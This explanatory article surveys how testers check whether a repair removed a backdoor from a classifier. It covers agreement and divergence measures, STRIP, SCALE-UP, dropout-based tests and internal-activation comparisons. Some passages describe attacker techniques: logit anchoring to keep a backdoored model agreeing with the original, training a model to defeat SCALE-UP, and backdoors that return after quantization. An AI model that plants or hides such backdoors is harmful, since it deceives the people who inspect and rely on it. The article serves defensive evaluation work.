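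High error consistency doesn't show that two models work the same way internally. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to be using the same strategy. They found that image classifiers with quite different designs made remarkably consistent errors. Some pictures are probably hard for any network trained on the same dataset.

### When the label stays the same but the confidence changes

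A classifier usually calculates a raw score, called a logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of class *i* is exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>), where *s*<sub>i</sub> is its logit. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. A repair can change the logits and probabilities a lot without changing any label.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, stop sign and speed limit sign. For one picture of a stop sign, the backdoored model gives probabilities *p* = (0.9, 0.1) and the repaired model gives *q* = (0.6, 0.4). Both models label the picture correctly, so churn, accuracy and error consistency don't measure the change in probabilities. But if a car brakes only when the probability of a stop sign is at least 0.8, it will brake with the backdoored model and not with the repaired one.

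The simplest measure of this change is the squared distance between the probabilities, Σ(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>. Here it is 0.3<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup>, or 0.18. A tester can calculate the same distance between logits. If each model's two logits sum to zero, they are 1.10 and −1.10 before the repair and 0.20 and −0.20 afterwards, and the squared distance is 1.61. Adding 1 to both of the repaired model's logits would raise the distance to 3.61 without changing its probabilities, so a logit distance can include differences that don't affect the model's behavior.

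Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, compares the probabilities as ratios:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *q*<sub>i</sub>)

In the example it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.226. The order of the models matters, since KL(*q*‖*p*) is 0.311. KL also has no upper limit, because it grows as *q* gives an ever smaller probability to a class that *p* considers likely. Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JS, avoids both problems by comparing each model with the average of the two, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

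JS(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*)

Here *m* is (0.75, 0.25) and JS is 0.063. Swapping the models doesn't change JS, and its maximum is ln 2, about 0.693.

| Measure for the stop-sign picture | Value |
|---|---|
| Label disagreement | 0 |
| Squared distance between probabilities | 0.18 |
| Squared distance between logits | 1.61 |
| KL(*p*‖*q*) | 0.226 |
| KL(*q*‖*p*) | 0.311 |
| JS(*p*, *q*) | 0.063 |

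Testers average these values over all test pictures, but very different changes can produce the same average. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on 31% of the pictures and nothing else changes, the mean KL is 0.07. It is also 0.07 if the model reverses its answer on just 1% of the pictures, with the probability of the original label falling from 0.999 to 0.001. The loss of confidence may matter little to a user who reads only the labels, while the reversals are new errors or corrections. Reporting churn alongside the mean KL distinguishes these cases.

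Probabilities can also reveal a weakened backdoor that ASR misses. Suppose a repaired traffic-sign model gives the target label a probability of 0.01 on ordinary stop signs and 0.40 on stop signs with the trigger. If the correct label still has a higher probability, the ASR is zero. But if the trigger has no such effect on a clean model, the repaired model still responds to the trigger, and a slightly stronger trigger might change the label.

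### Which models to compare, and on which pictures

The same amount of disagreement can be a good or bad sign, depending on which two models the tester compares and whether the images contain the trigger.

| Models compared | Pictures | If they agree closely | If they disagree widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and backdoored | clean | the repair preserved normal behaviour | the repair changed normal behaviour, for better or worse |
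| Repaired and backdoored | triggered | the model has retained the backdoor | the trigger no longer has its old effect |
| Repaired and clean | triggered | the repair removed the effect of this trigger | some of the backdoor remains, or the repair damaged the model |

The first comparison does not require knowing the trigger, only the model before and after the repair and some clean pictures. These should not be the pictures that the repair used for training. Many repairs train the model to label those correctly, so the two versions may agree on them more often than on new pictures.

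The second comparison should use only pictures that are from outside the target class and that the backdoored model gave the target label when the trigger was added. If the backdoor worked on only 40% of pictures to begin with, the two models may agree on the rest because the trigger changes neither model's output. With this selection, the share of pictures that still get the target label is almost the same as an ASR, so comparing labels adds little. But comparing probabilities can show that the backdoor is weaker but not gone.

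Disagreement with the backdoored model doesn't show that the repair restored correct behaviour. The repaired model from the previous section, which had 3% ASR and labelled 60% of triggered pictures correctly, disagrees with its backdoored version on nearly all of them. Suppose a clean model labels 91% of the same pictures correctly. The repaired and clean models can both be right on at most 60% of the pictures and make the same mistake on at most another 9%, so they disagree on at least 31%.

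The tester should also compare the repaired and clean models on the same pictures without the trigger. If the models disagree on 6% of clean pictures and 6.5% of triggered ones, most of the disagreement is unrelated to the trigger. If they disagree on 31% of triggered pictures instead, the trigger causes most of the disagreement, although it may also make the pictures harder for the clean model to classify.

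Recent work on repairs has begun to use the backdoored model as a reference. Song and colleagues argue that it is the natural reference for judging whether a repair preserved normal performance. Measuring churn could extend their class-by-class analysis. In their D3 case, one class lost 25 points while overall accuracy rose, and churn would show how many correct answers the repair broke in the classes that seemed unaffected.

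### How much clean models disagree with each other

Two clean models also disagree on some pictures. Training starts from random weights and usually presents the pictures in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that, because of this randomness, models trained on the same data can often give very different predictions for a typical input. If a repaired model disagrees with a clean model on 5% of triggered pictures, the backdoor may not be the cause.

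A tester can estimate the noise floor, the amount of disagreement to expect between clean models, by training several with different seeds. For example, the tester could train five models on the same unpoisoned data, with the same design and settings, and run them all on the same triggered pictures. The disagreement within each of the ten possible pairs shows the usual level and how much it varies. The tester then compares the repaired model with each of the five.

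Suppose the ten pairs of clean models disagree on 4% to 6% of the triggered pictures. If the repaired model disagrees with the clean models on 5%, the test shows no sign of the backdoor. If it disagrees on 15%, ordinary variation can't plausibly explain the difference. The tester can then check which labels the repaired model gives on the pictures where they disagree. If most are the target label, the backdoor has probably survived, but if they are spread over many classes, it is more likely that the repair damaged the model.

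A single clean model can't provide this range. Xu, Xu and Zhu train a never-poisoned model with the same seed as the backdoored one, which removes some of the random variation. But replacing the poisoned pictures changes the training steps, so the two models may still differ for reasons unrelated to what the backdoor does.

The disagreement between clean models trained from different seeds is too high a noise floor for comparing the repaired and backdoored models on clean pictures. Repairs usually start from the backdoored model's weights, so the two models should be much more alike than two models trained separately. If they differ as much as two separately trained clean models do, the repair has changed as many answers as training a new model would have. A fairer baseline is the number of answers that the same repair changes in a clean model.

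### Measuring how much a backdoor changes normal behaviour

Researchers first used these comparisons on backdoors to learn how planting one changes a model's other answers. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Neural Network Surgery* that a model can change in unwanted ways while its accuracy stays the same. In one of their examples, a chatbot taught to answer "happy new year" with the same greeting also gives that greeting to someone who says "I am happy".

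They measured such side effects with a consistency score, the Pearson correlation between the scores that individual inputs receive before and after the change. For a classifier, an input scores 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if it doesn't, so a correlation of 1 means that both models get exactly the same inputs right. When two models have the same accuracy, this correlation equals error consistency. Geirhos and colleagues reject correlation as a measure of agreement in general, but in the earlier example with accuracies of 94% and 92%, correlation and error consistency both round to 0.39.

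Zhang, Ren and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model that sorted film reviews from the IMDB website into positive and negative. Negative reviews that contained the rare word "cf" were to be classified as positive. Ordinary poisoning gave the backdoor a 100% success rate and lowered accuracy only from 93.59% to 93.26%, but the consistency score was just 0.697. The share of inputs on which exactly one of the models is right follows from the accuracies *a* and *b* and the correlation *r*:

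share = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*) − 2*r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

For the film reviews this is about 3.7%, which is also the churn because there are only two possible labels. About one review in 27 therefore changed label, although accuracy fell by only a third of a percentage point. When the researchers limited the change to 1,000 of the model's 110 million weights, the backdoor still worked every time and consistency rose to 0.941, which corresponds to a churn of about 0.7%.

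Later that year, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, distinguished global consistency, which they measured by accuracy, from instance-wise consistency, or agreement on individual inputs. They measured instance-wise consistency in five ways: squared distance between probabilities, squared distance between logits, KL divergence, a quantity they first named JS, and the correlation between the two models' correctness. They also proposed logit anchoring, a way for an attacker to increase instance-wise consistency.

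The attacker starts with a finished clean model and continues training it on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs. Logit anchoring adds a penalty whenever the logits for a clean input move away from those of the original model. If ε<sub>i</sub> is the change in the logit of class *i*, the training minimizes:

(ordinary training loss + λ Σ ε<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>) / (1 + λ)

The model learns both the normal task and the backdoor from the ordinary loss. A larger λ keeps its answers on clean inputs closer to the original model's, but too large a λ weakens the backdoor. For each dataset, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest sum of accuracy and ASR.

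In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker had a trained network and only 640 pictures, and used a five-pixel pattern as the trigger and class 0 as the target. For the film reviews, the attacker had 64 texts and again used the word "cf" as the trigger. The table compares each backdoored model with the clean original. It also includes a CIFAR-10 model that learned the backdoor during a full training run from random weights.

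| Data and method | ASR | Clean accuracy | Logit distance | Probability distance | KL | "JS" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original model | none | 94.72% | – | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, plain poisoning, 640 pictures | 97.63% | 93.58% | 1.387 | 0.011 | 0.071 | 0.110 | 0.697 |
| CIFAR-10, anchoring, 640 pictures | 97.28% | 94.41% | 0.356 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.859 |
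| CIFAR-10, plain poisoning, full training run | 99.57% | 94.74% | 1.428 | 0.012 | 0.193 | 0.186 | 0.547 |
| IMDB, original model | none | 93.59% | – | – | – | – | – |
| IMDB, plain poisoning, 64 texts | 99.96% | 78.91% | 3.054 | 0.188 | 1.009 | 1.582 | 0.350 |
| IMDB, anchoring, 64 texts | 99.88% | 84.85% | 1.540 | 0.113 | 0.702 | 1.012 | 0.470 |

On CIFAR-10, anchoring improved all five measures and weakened the backdoor almost not at all. Based on the correlation formula, we can estimate that plain poisoning with 640 pictures changed whether the model's answer was right on about 3.4% of the test pictures, while anchoring changed it on about 1.5%.

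The result for film reviews is less clear. Anchoring improved every measure compared with plain poisoning, but a method in the study that limits the number of changed weights did better on KL and "JS". Part of the rise in correlation comes from higher accuracy. A model with 78.91% accuracy can't have a correlation above 0.51 with a model at 93.59%, while one with 84.85% can reach 0.62. Single runs on this dataset are also unreliable. In five repeats, the anchored models' accuracy averaged 89.38%, well above that of the run in the table.

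The column headed "JS" does not contain Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its values would fit an average of KL in both directions, which is probably what the researchers calculated. In the first version of the paper, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues define the measure as (KL(*p*‖*p*\*) + KL(*p*‖*p*\*)) / 2, where *p* comes from the clean model and *p*\* from the backdoored one. This formula omits the average distribution that JS requires and repeats one term, so it reduces to ordinary KL. However, the values differ from those in the KL column, and one of them, 1.582, is far above the JS maximum of 0.693. A later version renames the measure "mean Kullback-Leibler divergence" but still repeats the term. For small changes, true JS is about a quarter of the two-way KL average, so the values in this column are not comparable with JS values from other papers.

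Zhang, Lyu and colleagues prove that for small logit changes, KL is at most half the sum of the squared changes, and the bound also holds for larger changes. But for plain poisoning on Tiny ImageNet, they report a KL of 0.684 and a logit distance of 0.678, which would violate the bound if the distance were a sum. The reported distances are therefore probably averages over the classes, and can be compared within one dataset but not between datasets with different numbers of classes.

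The CIFAR-10 model from the full training run is the best example of how similar accuracy can hide changes on individual pictures. Its accuracy differs from the clean model's by only 0.02 percentage points, or two pictures in 10,000. But a correlation of 0.547 means that about 225 pictures went from being classified correctly to incorrectly, and about 227 went from incorrectly to correctly.

Not all of those changes can be attributed to the backdoor. The tables don't compare two clean models trained with different seeds, so they don't show how much disagreement to expect without a backdoor. Another experiment suggests that the random start has a large effect. When training used the same full data but started from the clean model's weights, plain poisoning produced a correlation of 0.739, which means about 2.6% of pictures changed instead of 4.5%. Both backdoors had an ASR above 99%, so the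 extra disagreement probably comes mostly from training a new network from scratch.

### Why agreement can't clear a suspicious model

A company that gives a clean model to a contractor for a small adjustment can compare the returned model with the original, which a user who has downloaded a model can't do. If the contractor has inserted a backdoor using logit anchoring, the company will find that accuracy is almost the same and very few answers have changed. On CIFAR-10, either the anchored model or the original was right and the other wrong on about 1.5% of pictures. This is probably less than the difference between two clean models trained with different seeds, yet the trigger worked on 97% of pictures.

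The attacker can achieve this because the penalty applies only to clean inputs, while training still rewards the target label on triggered inputs. High agreement on clean inputs is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors, because an attacker who expects this comparison can train the model to pass it. Low agreement doesn't show that there is a backdoor either, since honest retraining also changes many answers.

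A backdoor that changes fewer normal answers may also be harder to remove. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried to repair three kinds of CIFAR-10 model with 2,000 pictures. Fine-tuning completely removed the backdoor from a model trained with it from scratch, partly removed it from a clean model that had later been poisoned in the plain way, and failed on the anchored model. NAD, with a separate clean model as its teacher, worked better, but it still left an ASR of about 20% in both models that started from a clean original, according to the later version of the paper.

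## Checking one model's consistency across altered inputs

A tester with only one model can change its inputs and see whether the outputs change. If the tester knows the trigger, the simplest change is to add it.

### Running each input with and without the trigger

In a paired test, the tester runs each picture twice, once with the trigger and once without, and counts how often the label changes. Take the repaired model from earlier, which labels 92% of pictures correctly without the trigger and 60% with it, and has an ASR of 3%. It could behave like this on 1,000 pictures from outside the target class:

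| Without the trigger | Label stays the same | Changes to the target label | Changes to another wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 20 | 300 | 920 |
| Wrong | 50 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 650 | 30 | 320 | 1,000 |

The trigger changes 35% of the labels, but ASR counts only the 3% that change to the target label.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) counts ASR in one of the ways described earlier, leaving out inputs that the model already gets wrong without the trigger. In this example, that gives a rate of 320 out of 920, or 34.8%, for an attack that aims at any wrong answer, compared with 2.2% for an attack with a target label.

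As with ASR, the tester should run the same test on a clean model for comparison. *WeDef* (2022), a study of text classifiers, requires that a trigger leave a clean model's prediction unchanged. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, this rule allows "truck" as a trigger but excludes "happy", which affects the correct answer. The tester can also compare the probabilities with and without the trigger, using a divergence from the previous section.

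Some metrics measure whether a repair restores the original answer. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) divides robust accuracy after the repair by clean accuracy before it, then subtracts the result from 1. The ideal score is 0. If the example model had 94% clean accuracy before the repair, it scores 0.36. The score is an average, so it doesn't track individual inputs.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tests models that classify the nodes of a graph, and its Defense Recovery Rate is the share of attacked nodes that return to the label they had before the attack. For repairs that train the model to resist the trigger, the expected rate is (1 − ρ) / (*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of classes and ρ is the share of attacked nodes that already had the target label. This formula rests on the simplified assumptions that the trigger dominates the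 input and that training pushes the answers evenly towards the other classes, so the model is more or less guessing among them. With ten classes and ρ = 0.1, the expected rate is only 10%.

### STRIP: blending an input with other pictures

STRIP is a detection method for users who don't know the trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, reasoned that a strong fixed trigger overrides everything else in a picture. A triggered picture should therefore keep the target label even when the tester blends it with other pictures. The method checks one incoming picture at a time:

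1. Draw *N* clean pictures at random from a held-out set. Gao and colleagues usually drew 100.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of the incoming picture.
3. Run the model on every blend and record the probabilities.
4. Calculate the entropy of each blend's probabilities, then take the average.
5. Flag the incoming picture if the average is unusually low.

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. If *y*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of class *i* for blend *n*, then:

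*H*<sub>n</sub> = −Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *y*<sub>i</sub>

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *H*<sub>n</sub>

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of one class. With ten classes, its maximum is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.32. To set the threshold, the user calculates *H* for clean pictures, fits a normal distribution to the results and finds the value below which, for example, 1% of clean pictures should fall.

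In one demonstration, Gao and colleagues blended a handwritten 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the backdoored model's predictions varied. When they added the trigger, a small square, to the 8, the model classified every blend as a 7, the target label.

A made-up example with three classes and three blends shows what the formula measures:

| Incoming picture | Blend 1 | Blend 2 | Blend 3 | *H* |
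|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Clean | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.49 |
| Clean, with an overconfident model | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |

The overconfident model gives each blend a different label, yet *H* is as low as it is for the triggered picture. This is because the formula averages the model's uncertainty on each blend and doesn't measure whether the labels agree. *H* therefore tests consistency only if the model becomes unsure when given a blend of two clean pictures.

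In the original experiments, the models became unsure about clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean pictures was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered ones was below 0.00000001. With thresholds set to reject 1% of clean pictures, STRIP caught every triggered picture in four of five tests and missed 1.85% in the fifth. The thresholds ranged from 0.02 to 0.38, so an entropy that is suspicious in one model can be normal in another. In another test, on a smaller network, most of the triggered pictures that STRIP missed no longer received the target label anyway.

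### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

STRIP needs the model's probabilities, but many online services return only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a test for that case. The tester brightens the picture by multiplying every pixel value by 3, then by 5, 7, 9 and 11, and counts how often the original label survives. If *C*(*x*) is the label of picture *x* and *S* is the set of multipliers, the scaled prediction consistency is:

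SPC(*x*) = (number of *n* in *S* for which *C*(*n* · *x*) = *C*(*x*)) / (size of *S*)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and anything above 1 is set to 1. A dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, while a pixel of 0.4 becomes 1 at every step. Suppose the model labels the five brightened versions of a dog picture as dog, dog, cat, bird and bird. The picture's SPC is 2/5, or 0.4. If the model assigns the same picture with a patch to class 0 both before brightening and in all five brightened versions, the SPC is 1. The tester flags pictures with an SPC above a chosen threshold.

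Guo and colleagues prove that triggered pictures keep the target label when brightened, but only for a simplified model in which the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks usually poison far fewer, so the experiments are better evidence. As pictures were brightened, backdoored CIFAR-10 models became less confident in the labels they had first given clean pictures, but their confidence stayed fairly stable for triggered ones.

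Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that the limit on pixel values causes errors in both directions. Black and white pixels don't change when multiplied, so a clean picture made up mostly of these keeps its label and looks suspicious. A white patch can disappear when the area around it also turns white. The method also raises many false alarms on clean pictures from the target class. On a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, Hou and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 72.7% for that class and 29.0% for the others.

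### Running the same input repeatedly

Some models can give the same unaltered picture different labels on different runs. One cause is dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons on each run. Developers normally use it only during training. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) describes a backdoor that needs no trigger in the input and activates when dropout switches off a chosen neuron. The attacker leaves dropout on after training, at a rate of 0.1%, so any picture should receive the attacker's target label about once in 1,000 runs.

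Salem and colleagues introduced two measures of how stable such a model is otherwise:

- **Label consistency** gives a picture a score of 1 if it receives the same label on every run, ignoring runs in which the backdoor activates, and 0 if it doesn't. The final figure is the average over all test pictures.
- **Posterior similarity** compares the probabilities from each run with those from the next. For probabilities *p* and *q*, it uses the cosine similarity, Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>*q*<sub>i</sub> / (√Σ *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> √Σ *q*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>), then averages over runs and pictures.

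Across 5,000 runs per picture, posterior similarity and label consistency were both 1 on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, posterior similarity was also 1 but label consistency was 0.78. A single stray label in 5,000 runs reduces a picture's label consistency to zero, so the figure depends heavily on the number of runs. Stray labels appeared in fewer than 0.5% of runs.

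Neither measure can show that a repair has removed this backdoor. Label consistency leaves out the runs in which the backdoor activates, so it can be 1 even when the backdoor works perfectly. Posterior similarity includes those runs, but one activation in 1,000 runs affects only two comparisons in 1,000 and lowers the average by at most about 0.002. The tester has to count how often the target label appears and compare that with a clean model running the same dropout. This takes many runs, because with a one-in-1,000 activation rate, a test of 500 runs on one picture would miss the backdoor 61% of the time. Turning dropout off stops the backdoor from activating but leaves the rule in the weights. Differences between computers can also change a model's outputs, which a later section covers.

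Testers can use dropout themselves to look for ordinary backdoors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, switched it on in trained models and measured the shift ratio, the share of runs in which a picture's label changed. In CIFAR-10 models with BadNets and WaNet backdoors, a suitable dropout rate changed about 80% of the labels of clean pictures, mostly to the target label, and almost none of the labels of triggered ones. For their detector they used the fall in confidence, because confidence can drop even when the label stays the same:

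PSU(*x*) = *P*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) without dropout − average *P*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) with dropout

Here *c* is the label predicted without dropout and *P*<sub>c</sub> is its probability. If dropout lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, PSU is 0.55. A drop from 0.99 to 0.97 gives a PSU of only 0.02, which suggests a trigger. Li and colleagues had first tried measuring the spread of confidence across runs, which worked for BadNets but not for WaNet.

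### Where the detectors fail

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. ISSBA is an attack with a faint trigger that differs from input to input. Two teams tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10, with the following results.

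| Attack | STRIP, Guo and colleagues | STRIP, Hou and colleagues | SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP, Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.918 | 0.672 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.945 | 0.942 |

Both teams found that STRIP works on patch triggers but fails on warped pictures and input-specific triggers, probably because these don't survive blending. They disagree about how well SCALE-UP detects WaNet, and SCALE-UP's inventors reported the better figure. Li and colleagues, who used both methods to search training data, also found that SCALE-UP's results depend on the dataset. It flagged 87% of WaNet pictures on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on GTSRB, where it also flagged 31% of clean pictures.

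Backdoors that work only on inputs from certain classes are another weak point. Gao and colleagues trained one that succeeded on 98.2% of triggered pictures from seven source classes. The entropies of clean and triggered pictures still differed, but not clearly enough for a user without triggered examples to set a threshold. *TED++* (2025) reports that newer detectors also perform poorly on such backdoors.

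Attackers can also train a model to pass a particular test. Guo and colleagues penalized the model during training for predicting the target label on brightened pictures that contained the trigger, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. But the penalty also made the trigger fragile, and a small amount of random noise often stopped it from working.

In the 2026 evaluations, the methods' results varied widely with the data and the type of model. *RPP* (2026) tested them on models trained on datasets with unequal class sizes. Against BadNets, STRIP caught 98.5% of triggered pictures when classes were balanced, but only 18.6% at an imbalance ratio of 200, where it also flagged 20.1% of clean pictures. *DetectViT* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 31% to 65% for SCALE-UP on vision transformers, a newer type of image model. In the speaker-recognition tests of *STEP* (2026), STRIP was almost perfect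 on triggers that add a sound to the recording, but SCALE-UP was no better than guessing. Making a recording louder doesn't strengthen the trigger the way brightening a picture can.

*IDEA* (2026) tested both methods on AI agents that operate a computer through its screen. STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers but at most 16.9% of any other type. SCALE-UP flagged no inputs because its score can take only a few values, and the threshold needed to keep false alarms at 1% was the highest possible score, which no input can exceed.

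### What a closed gap says about a repair

Researchers built these methods to find triggered inputs, but a tester who knows the trigger can also use them to check a repair by measuring the gap in consistency between clean and triggered pictures before and after it. If the repair worked, the gap should close, because the trigger should have no special effect on a clean model. Experiments on clean models support this. Confidence fell at about the same rate for clean and triggered pictures when Guo and colleagues brightened the pictures and when Hou and colleagues scaled up some of the model's weights. Li and colleagues found similar shift ratios for both kinds of picture under dropout.

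If a repaired model still has a gap that a clean model lacks, the trigger still has a special effect. A closed gap is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, since the gap can close while the backdoor still works. Suppose a repair divides all of a model's logits by four. Every label stays the same, so the ASR doesn't change, but the model becomes less confident. In the three-class example, the triggered picture's entropy rises from 0.16 to 1.35 and the clean picture's from 1.49 to 1.58. The gap shrinks from 1.32 to 0.23, and a threshold set before the repair would no longer flag the triggered picture. SCALE-UP's score would stay the same because it uses only labels.

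Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored model to give random labels to blends of triggered pictures, which made the entropies of clean and triggered pictures similar. The attack success rate was still 99.95%. But the entropy of clean pictures was always above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32, whereas it averaged 1.11 in an ordinary backdoored model with the same trigger. A tester who compared only the two entropies would miss the backdoor, but one who also checked how high the entropy of clean pictures was would see that something was wrong.

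A repair can reverse the meaning of the score. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) runs STRIP on a deliberately altered copy of the backdoored model, where high entropy indicates a trigger. Testers should therefore report the entropies of clean and triggered pictures separately, before and after the repair, and set a new threshold for the repaired model. They should also check whether the blends of a triggered picture still receive the target label, because entropy alone doesn't reveal the label.

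The gap can also close when the backdoor is weaker but not gone. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), STRIP could no longer separate clean from triggered pictures once the trigger had become too weak to survive blending. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a model whose gap closed after a backdoor-removal step. When the user then stored the weights at lower precision, a common way to make a model smaller and faster, the backdoor worked again and the low entropies returned.

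## Comparing what happens inside the models

A repair can stop a trigger from changing a network's labels while the network still responds to the trigger internally. An image classifier processes a picture in layers, and each layer passes numbers called activations to the next. The last layer computes each class's score by multiplying the activations it receives by its weights and adding the results. Suppose one neuron just before the last layer has an activation of 0 on ordinary pictures and 5 on pictures with the trigger patch, and its weight for class 0 is 3. The patch then adds 15 to the score of class 0, which may be enough to give that class the highest score. If a repair changes that weight to 0, the patch adds nothing to the score and the attack success rate (ASR) falls sharply. But the neuron's activation still rises to 5 whenever the patch appears, and a later change to the weights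 could connect it to class 0 again.

### Finding the neurons that respond to the trigger

To look for such a response, a tester first needs to know which neurons to examine. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of a neuron is its activation on a picture with the trigger minus its activation on the same picture without it. Zheng and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, together with a pruning method named CLP. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, write it like this for neuron *i* in layer *l*, where *x* is the picture and δ the trigger:

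TAC<sub>l,i</sub>(*x*) = *f*<sub>l,i</sub>(*x* + δ) − *f*<sub>l,i</sub>(*x*)

The tester averages this over many pictures. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | Average activation without the patch | Average activation with the patch | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| D | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Neurons A and D respond most to the patch. The small drop in neuron C may only mean that the patch covers something the neuron normally responds to. It is safer to average the sizes of the changes, because positive and negative changes can cancel out. For example, a neuron whose activation rises by 3 on half the pictures and falls by 3 on the rest has an average TAC of 0.

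### Comparing those neurons across models

To compute their backdoor existence coefficient, Zhu and colleagues first use TAC to find the neurons most related to the trigger in each layer of the backdoored model. They then run only triggered pictures through the backdoored, repaired and clean models, and record the activations of the neurons in those same positions.

To compare two models, they use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. It measures whether pictures that produce similar activations in one model also produce similar activations in the other. In its simplest form, the calculation has four steps:

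1. Put one model's activations in a table with a row for each picture and a column for each activation, and subtract from each column its average.
2. For every pair of pictures *i* and *j*, multiply their two rows entry by entry and add up the products. Call the result *K*<sub>ij</sub>. It is high if both pictures push the activations away from the average in the same direction.
3. Do the same for the other model, and call the results *L*<sub>ij</sub>.
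4. Calculate how closely the two sets of results match:

CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup> · Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup>)

CKA is 1 if the two patterns are the same apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. When each model has only one activation per picture, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation.

### The backdoor existence coefficient

A clean model also resembles the backdoored model to some extent, because both have learned to recognize the same classes. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescale each layer so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Let *S*<sub>D</sub> be the CKA between the repaired and backdoored models in one layer, and *S*<sub>C</sub> the CKA between the clean and backdoored models. The CKA of the backdoored model with itself is 1, so the layer's score is:

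(*S*<sub>D</sub> − *S*<sub>C</sub>) / (1 − *S*<sub>C</sub>)

The coefficient is the average of these scores over all layers. Suppose a small network has three layers with these similarities:

| Layer | Clean and backdoored, *S*<sub>C</sub> | Repaired and backdoored, *S*<sub>D</sub> | Layer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

In layer 2, the repaired model is 0.45 above the clean model and the backdoored model is 0.60 above it, so the layer's score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The coefficient is the average of the three layers' scores, 0.58. That average doesn't show that the repaired model has moved most of the way towards the clean one in layer 3 but has changed little in the first two layers. Zhu and colleagues give the coefficient a range of 0 to 1, but a layer's score is negative if the repaired model resembles the backdoored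 one less than the clean model does.

### High scores after successful repairs

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, repaired models with an ASR close to zero still had high coefficients, the internal resemblance mentioned earlier. The coefficient also differed between repairs with similar ASRs. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over seven attacks was 2.40% after FST and 2.09% after SAU. But FST had a notably high coefficient, while SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU had relatively low ones.

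They suggest the difference comes from how the repairs work. SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU have training goals similar to adversarial training, in which a model learns to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately disturbs it. SAU and I-BAU disturb the input, and FT-SAM disturbs the weights. This pushes the whole network to stop amplifying small disturbances, including a trigger. FST resets layers near the output, which is closer to changing the one weight in the opening example.

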